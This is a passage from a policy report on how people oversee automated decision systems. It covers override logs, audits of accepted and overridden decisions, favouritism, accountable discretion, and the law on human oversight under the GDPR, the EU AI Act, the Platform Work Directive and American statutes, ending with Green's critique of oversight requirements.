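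Finally, the organisation should tell staff how their cases turned out, including those where they followed the system. A worker who hears only about her overrides cannot learn when she should have made one. When the outcome is unknown, as after a dismissed call, the organisation should tell her so, because she may otherwise take silence as a sign that she was right.

### What the reasons can reveal

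A shared log of these notes would let an analyst find a pattern that no single worker can see, such as the false shortfalls that Horizon created in many branches.

Suppose a hotline's staff make 60 overrides, and the analyst sorts their reasons as follows.

| Reason | Overrides | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| A relative has moved in or out | 22 | Missing variable |
| The file shows earlier reports that the score seems to ignore | 9 | Faulty data |
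| The child is safe elsewhere, so a visit would achieve nothing | 14 | Target does not fit the decision |
| Other reasons | 15 | None clear |

The nine complaints about earlier reports are worth investigating at once, because a programmer can check the data directly. A log like this might have exposed Allegheny County's software fault sooner.

Staff gave a relative's move as the reason for 22 overrides, but relatives may move just as often in families whose scores staff accept, so these overrides don't prove that the model needs a new variable. The agency should first ask whether a relative has moved in every case for a few months, or in a random sample of cases. It can then see whether moves are more common in dangerous cases than in safe ones with similar scores. If they aren't, the agency should tell staff to stop using moves as a reason to override.

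The 14 children who were safe elsewhere raise a different problem. The model may predict removal from home well, but the screener has to decide whether a visit would help. More data on these children would not fix that mismatch. The agency could change the model's target, or exclude children in custody and hospital from the automatic default. Reasons of this kind are valuable because they can help the agency spot a bad target, which it cannot do from accuracy figures.

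An override log contains only the problems that staff notice and are willing to write down. Staff may also give less honest reasons if managers use the log to assess individuals, because they will learn which reasons are safe to give.

### An audit of 1,000 cases

To find the errors that staff miss, an organisation has to review some of the automated decisions they accepted. The accepted decisions may include the worst ones. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate.

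The sample of cases that managers review has to be random. If they review only cases that led to a complaint, they will mostly hear from clients who have the time and confidence to complain.

In an invented example, staff handle 1,000 cases and override the system in 60. An auditor takes a random half of the overrides and a random tenth of the accepted recommendations. She gives reviewers the evidence available at the time and any later outcomes, but hides which decision came from the system.

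| | Cases | Reviewed | System wrong in the sample | Estimated system errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overridden | 60 | 30 | 18 | 36 |
| Accepted | 940 | 94 | 5 | 50 |

The auditor estimates that the system was wrong in 86 cases. Staff corrected 36 of these, or about 42%, and missed 50. They also made 24 new errors by overriding recommendations that were right. The 1,000 decisions therefore contain about 74 errors, compared with 86 if staff had always followed the system.

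Auditing only the overrides would have shown that staff were right 60% of the time but not that they had missed 50 errors, and the manager might have concluded that oversight was working well. Auditing only the accepted cases would have found those errors, but not whether the overrides did more good than harm.

These estimates are rough because the samples are small. The 95% range for missed errors is about 25 to 110. For justified overrides it is about 28 to 44, so the overrides may have added a few errors or prevented nearly 30. Only 30 overrides remain unreviewed, so the auditor should review those as well. She can narrow the range for missed errors by sampling more accepted cases. If some kinds of error do far more harm, she can take more cases from the groups where she expects them and adjust the totals for the extra sampling.

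The audit only partly solves the problem of missing outcomes, because reviewers who judge whether a dismissed call should have led to a visit may share the screener's mistake. The agency could send a social worker to a small random sample of families it would normally leave alone. This would provide real outcomes, but it would intrude on families against whom there is little evidence. The agency cannot use statistics alone to decide whether the information justifies the intrusion, because that is an ethical question.

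### Inconsistency, favouritism and cost

Overrides can lead to different decisions for two people with the same record. That is sometimes the purpose, because the people may differ in ways the record does not show. The difference is unfair when staff treat the same fact differently. An agency can test for this by giving several workers the same old cases and comparing their answers.

Even when staff share the same aims, their overrides may make decisions less fair overall if each office sees only its own clients. Tschiatschek and colleagues divided their housing data into two groups and simulated a separate overseer for each. When the overseers corrected individual decisions, accuracy rose from 45% to 55%, but one fairness measure got about 20% worse, while the other changed by less than the uncertainty in its estimate. The researchers suggest showing staff current statistics on decisions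 across the whole organisation, and carefully reviewing the reasons of anyone who often departs from the recommendations.

Favouritism is a more serious objection. *Man and machine* describes cases where departing from recommendations was associated with longer sentences for Black convicts, which suggests that bias may explain some of the departures. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* cites research in which judges' discretion widened racial disparities in pretrial detention. But Allegheny County's staff narrowed a racial gap. *Man and machine* also cites a review of 21 articles that found little evidence of unequal effects by race or ethnicity, though the reviewers complained that there were few good studies.

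An organisation has to check its own overrides. It should compare groups at similar scores, and look at the recommendations staff accepted as well as those they rejected, because a worker may show favour by letting a lenient recommendation stand for one client and scrutinising it for another. Staff should also pass any case that involves someone they know to a colleague. Requiring documentary proof would prevent more favouritism, but it would rule out evidence such as the fear in a caller's voice. An agency could accept such evidence as grounds for a visit, and ask for something more verifiable before dismissing a high-risk call.

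The staff time needed for overrides depends mainly on how much the organisation audits. In the example, suppose each of the 60 overrides takes five extra minutes, 20 of them need a second reader for 15 minutes, and each of the 124 audited cases takes 15 minutes. The total is 41 hours, or about two and a half minutes per case, and 31 of those hours are for the audit. Since the overrides prevented about 12 errors overall, each error avoided took nearly three and a half hours. That time is easy to justify if the error would have left a child in danger, but hard to justify if it would have sent out the wrong coupon. Larger organisations need less time per case, because an audit's precision depends mostly on sample size. The same 124 reviews would be almost as precise for 10,000 cases.

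The override rate may also become a new target. naviHealth's case managers had to keep within 1% of a prediction, but a minimum number of overrides would distort decisions too, because staff would override harmless recommendations to reach it. A limit on overrides per period can also encourage unnecessary ones. In Pokharel and colleagues' model, saving an override becomes less valuable as the end of the period approaches, so a worker with some left should use them for smaller and smaller gains.

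Managers should publish the audit's estimates of how many system errors staff missed and how many errors their overrides added, and should not set a target for the override rate. These estimates are harder to manipulate than the rate, because an extra override improves them only if it is right. A manager under pressure could still choose lenient reviewers, so reviewers should work for someone else, and a second group should re-examine some of their cases.

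### Accountable discretion

Goldsmith and Yang propose a broader answer to these objections, which they call accountable discretion. Public administrators have traditionally believed that giving frontline staff more discretion makes it harder to hold them to account. Goldsmith and Yang argue that AI can increase both discretion and accountability by giving workers relevant information when they make decisions and giving their supervisors records that are easy to search.

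In Vital City's *Government AI, the Road to More Bureaucratic Discretion and Accountability*, Goldsmith describes a New York restaurant owner who was fined for leaving mozzarella out of the fridge while making pizzas. Under accountable discretion, the inspector could see that this was the first problem in an otherwise clean kitchen and give a warning. The supervisor would not have to read every file, because software would show which inspectors gave warnings at twice the rate of their colleagues in similar neighbourhoods, and whether fines correlated more closely with the owner's race than with the seriousness of the violation.

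The proposal deals well with favouritism that shows up across many cases. It also improves on rules that force every inspector to act the same way. But an unusual pattern is only a reason to look further. Suppose 40 inspectors each find 30 violations, and each inspector has a 10% chance of giving a warning for any one violation. About three inspectors will give at least twice the expected number of warnings by chance alone. Others may give more warnings because they work in areas with more first-time mistakes. Goldsmith suggests that an unusual rate should lead to "a coaching conversation", which is sensible as long as the supervisor is prepared to accept that the inspector may have been right.

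The record may also be less complete than it looks. It can show that a screener overrode a low score at 9.14 a.m., but it cannot show the caller's fear unless the screener describes it or the agency keeps a recording. It also cannot show whether the override was right. The supervisor still needs outcomes or an audit to judge that, and the audit has to include the inspectors whose rates look normal, because no one will stand out in an office where everyone ignores the same danger.

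Monitoring may change the behaviour it records. Goldsmith and Yang cite research in which legal professionals resisted oversight by obscuring data and stalling. They also cite a study of Swiss employment services in which employability scores encouraged caseworkers to prioritise easier clients. Goldsmith said in an interview with Harvard Kennedy School that such oversight "cannot become surveillance". He called for clear limits on monitoring and procedures that let employees and residents challenge decisions. Neither he nor Yang specifies how much monitoring is too much. A practical limit would be to let supervisors see patterns across a team but open an individual's record only for a random audit or a specific complaint.

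Goldsmith and Yang describe their paper as mainly conceptual and call for experiments and studies of administrative data to test its ideas. A city could start by choosing some teams of restaurant inspectors at random and letting them replace fines with warnings, with a short reason for each. Other inspectors, who did not know which teams had the new power, would make unannounced visits to a sample of restaurants inspected by teams with and without it. If the kitchens were equally clean and similar owners received warnings at similar rates, the city would have evidence that its inspectors could use more discretion without doing harm.

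## What the law requires of human oversight

Laws now require some organisations to involve a person in automated decisions, but they differ in how much power that person must have. Some require only that a person take part, so a clerk who approves a list of names without reading it may satisfy them. Others require the organisation to give that person authority to change the outcome, though this may make little difference in practice. Clerks at Poland's job centres were allowed to override the software but hardly ever did.

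### Decisions made solely by software

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online loan application.

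The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice that lawyers usually call SCHUFA, after the German credit agency. The court held that Article 22 is a ban in principle, which applies even if the person affected does not invoke it. An organisation may make a decision covered by Article 22 only if it needs the decision for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. It must then provide safeguards, including at least the chance for the person to have a human intervene, to give their side and to contest the decision.

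A lender refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. The agency told her what her score was and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that its customers made the decisions. The court disagreed. According to the German court that had referred the case, banks refused a loan almost every time the score was too low. If a lender "draws strongly" on a score like this, calculating the score is itself a decision under Article 22. Otherwise SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the score to her, and the bank couldn't explain it because it would not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

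A right to contest a decision is of little use to people who get no explanation of it, because they have to prove a computer wrong without seeing how it works. British sub-postmasters in effect had to do this.

The ruling makes it harder to present an automated decision as a human one when a person merely passes it on. It is less clear how the ruling applies to an agency that calculates its own scores, because part of the court's reasoning concerned the gap between a credit agency and a separate lender. Strong reliance on scores is also hard to prove from refusal rates, since a bank's staff may have examined the applications and agreed with the scores.

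Regulators have therefore tried to define real involvement. The new Article 22A of the UK GDPR treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The ICO, Britain's data-protection regulator, explains that the reviewer must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. Spain's data-protection agency, the AEPD, also tells organisations in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* to look for pressure on reviewers, such as a limit on how many decisions they may dispute or a penalty for disputing them. By that standard, a fixed limit on overrides would look suspicious, and naviHealth's 1% target even more so.

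### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is more specific about what the overseer must be able to do. It covers systems that it classes as high-risk, including many used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Article 14 is mainly a duty on providers, the companies that develop these systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, they must design a high-risk system so that the people assigned to oversee it can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

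- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it goes wrong
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely.

The fourth item is a power to change the outcome, so a system that cut off people's benefits and gave staff no way to restore them would not meet it. The second item, awareness of bias, is much weaker, because the trial with doctors in Pakistan suggests that being aware of a bias does not remove it.

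The Act sets its strictest oversight rule for software that identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). Good design cannot secure that authority by itself, because a manager could still forbid a nurse to press an override button. Employers must also tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

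Deployers remain free to organise their own staff and resources. Article 26 sets no minimum time for checking a case and does not protect an overseer from punishment for overriding the system. A generous reading of "support" might include both, but an organisation could easily read it more narrowly. Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. A child-protection agency that kept them for only six months would delete them long before it knew whether a court had removed the child within two years.

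As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to National Law Review, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices.

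If an organisation starts using a high-risk system before the relevant date, the duties apply only if its design is later changed significantly. A private employer could therefore install recruitment software in November 2027, leave its design unchanged and remain exempt from Articles 14 and 26 indefinitely. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

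The same amendment weakened a duty that already applied. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough, but now they only have to take measures to help them develop that understanding. The reason given in the preamble is the burden on smaller firms.

The AI Act also leaves out software that only carries out rules people have written. Robodebt would probably have fallen outside it, although it needed an effective override as much as any learning model. Article 22 of the GDPR does not have this gap, because it covers any kind of automated processing of personal data.

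### When the software decides about the worker

Sometimes a decision concerns the frontline worker herself. The driver in Enriquez's commentary, for example, may lose her job if she avoids a hazardous road that her app chose.

The EU's Platform Work Directive, also from 2024, covers people who find work through apps, including Uber and Deliveroo workers, cleaners, carers and translators. Article 10 requires a human to make any decision to suspend a worker or end her contract. Platforms must also have enough people to oversee automated decisions, with the authority to override them. Platforms may not dismiss or discipline these overseers for doing their job, a protection that Article 26 of the AI Act lacks.

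Workers also get the right to receive information about the automated systems, to have a human review significant decisions and to contest those decisions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive*. The driver still could not change the app's route on the spot. But if the platform suspended her for leaving it, she could tell a person about the hazard, and that person could reverse the suspension.

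A directive generally binds private companies only through national law, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to pass the laws this one requires. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026), a news report by Hungary's 444.hu citing a count by EUobserver, reports that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of the directive. Human Rights Watch's *EU: Act Now on Gig Worker Protections* (2026) reports that eight governments, including Germany's, had not even published a draft by late November. The EU has an estimated 43 million platform workers, so millions of them will have to wait for these rights. The European Commission can take late governments to court, and in 2025 the court fined Germany €34 million for its delay over a different directive.

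### American statutes

Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in July 2026, deals with the kind of decision at issue in the naviHealth case. According to Knight's *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, the law requires a medical director to review each refusal individually before a health plan refuses a claim or a request for treatment as medically unnecessary. The director must use their own medical judgment and may not rely solely on a recommendation from another source.

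The law specifies who must decide and how, which makes it stronger than a requirement that a human be involved. Software may still gather data, apply rules and make recommendations. The law applies only to refusals, which may harm a patient's health if they are wrong, whereas a wrongly approved claim costs the insurer some money.

But "not solely" is hard to enforce, as the doubts about naviHealth's medical directors suggest. A director who signed 300 refusals in an eight-hour day would have 96 seconds for each, and the log would show her name and a time whether or not she had opened the file. The law also gives no power to the case manager who has met the patient.

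Knight describes reviewers who approve recommendations in batches, and proposes that insurers preserve the exact data, rules and recommendation behind each decision so that an auditor can reconstruct what the reviewer saw. CureIS, which produced the article, sells software to health plans and so has an interest in this remedy. The preserved records would still help an auditor, who cannot judge a refusal from March using a file that staff have since updated.

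California's 2026 ban on firing decisions made by AI alone raises the same problem as the word "solely" in the GDPR. The ban rules out dismissals with no human involvement, but any further protection for workers depends on what a manager has to examine before signing.

### A contract clause in New York

Staff can also win protection through a union contract. About 15,000 New York nurses went on strike in January 2026. After 41 days, they won a three-year contract with safeguards against AI, according to Thubron's *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI*.

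The two sides soon disagreed about what those safeguards covered. At Montefiore, a hospital in the Bronx, 12 nurses worked in utilisation review, which means showing insurers that a patient's care is medically necessary. Truthdig's *New York City Nurses Say AI Is Replacing Them* (2026) tells the story mainly through one of them, Marilyn Shuler. When the nurses returned from the strike in February, they had to use software from Datavant to send information to insurers. They assumed it was for clearing the strike backlog, but managers told them to keep using it afterwards. In July the hospital laid off all 12.

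The nurses' union says that software replaced them and that this broke the new contract. Montefiore calls the union's claims "inaccurate and misleading" and denies that it replaced workers with Datavant. A spokesperson described the software as a non-clinical program that helps with paperwork, but did not address whether it uses AI. Datavant's website calls its product an AI platform. The timing fits the nurses' account but does not prove it, because a hospital can cut jobs for other reasons. Whether Montefiore breached the contract depends on the wording of the relevant clause and on how much of the nurses' judgment the software took over.

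Most of the statutes protect human involvement in a decision but don't protect jobs. If a hospital has one manager sign off on decisions and lays off the nurses who knew the patients, a person is still involved, but much of the evidence that was never recorded is lost. A union contract can address this directly, and the union can enforce it without waiting for a regulator. But the contract expires, and it covers only the staff who negotiated it.

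### Green's objection

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that such policies can make matters worse. Of the 41 he examined, some restrict decisions made solely by software, some require that staff keep their discretion, and some require "meaningful" oversight.

Lawmakers who require human oversight accept that an algorithm is too risky to use by itself, but allow it if a person oversees it. Green argues that people generally can't provide the oversight these laws assume, because they miss the system's errors and override its good advice. He concludes that the requirement gives officials and the public a false sense of security, and lets an agency go on using a system that it would otherwise have had to repair or reject. When something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame the worker who was supposed to stop it.

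The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026), which oversees the EU's own institutions, states that human oversight should not substitute for fixing an unsafe or unreliable system. If a system needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm, the institution should not put it into use until it has dealt with the risks. This rule is sensible as long as nobody applies it just by counting overrides.

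The usual reply to Green is that vague duties fail, but specific ones can be tested. His evidence shows that people often oversee algorithms badly, not that they inevitably do. Allegheny County's staff caught some badly wrong scores because they could open the original files, and a rule could require that kind of access. DLA Piper, a law firm, says the EDPS checklist covers trained users, logs, appeals, analysis of failures and the authority to override or suspend a system. An institution could document all of these and still have overseers who don't notice errors, so a regulator would also need to test what the overseers do. The following tests are suggestions based on duties in the AI Act, which does not prescribe them.

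| Duty | Possible test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Interpret the output correctly | Ask overseers what a particular score means | They take a score of 5 out of 20 for a 5% risk |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Give overseers old cases, some with wrong outputs | They do worse on those than colleagues who saw no output |
| Override the output | Follow up a random sample of overrides | Supervisors reversed sound ones or punished staff for them |
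| Stop the system | Hold an unannounced drill | Nobody on duty can stop it |

Green's own proposal also relies on evidence, but he wants it before an agency adopts the system. The agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show that its planned oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

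Suppose a benefits agency asks 20 caseworkers to judge 250 old claims each, with the system's recommendations in front of them, and the system is wrong on 500 of the 5,000 claims. The caseworkers correct 200 of those errors but introduce 300 new ones, so 600 decisions are wrong instead of 500. Under most current rules, the agency could still present the caseworkers as a safeguard, whereas Green's proposal would require it to redesign their role or defend the system without them.

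The test's figures look more conclusive than they are. Caseworkers who know they are in a trial may check more carefully than usual, and for many old cases nobody knows the right answer. The result also goes out of date when the supplier changes the model, so the agency would need to repeat the test. The proposal could also protect bad existing practice, because nobody has to prove that unaided staff decide well. The Dutch officials who gave a girl a smaller grant because she could sew would never have had to pass such a test. An agency should therefore compare the new arrangement with its present one as well as with the software alone.

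Public approval also depends on honest evidence. If the agency that wants the system writes the only account of how it works, the people who approve it may learn as little as the Australian cabinet committee that considered Robodebt. Someone independent of the agency would have to run the test or at least check the results.
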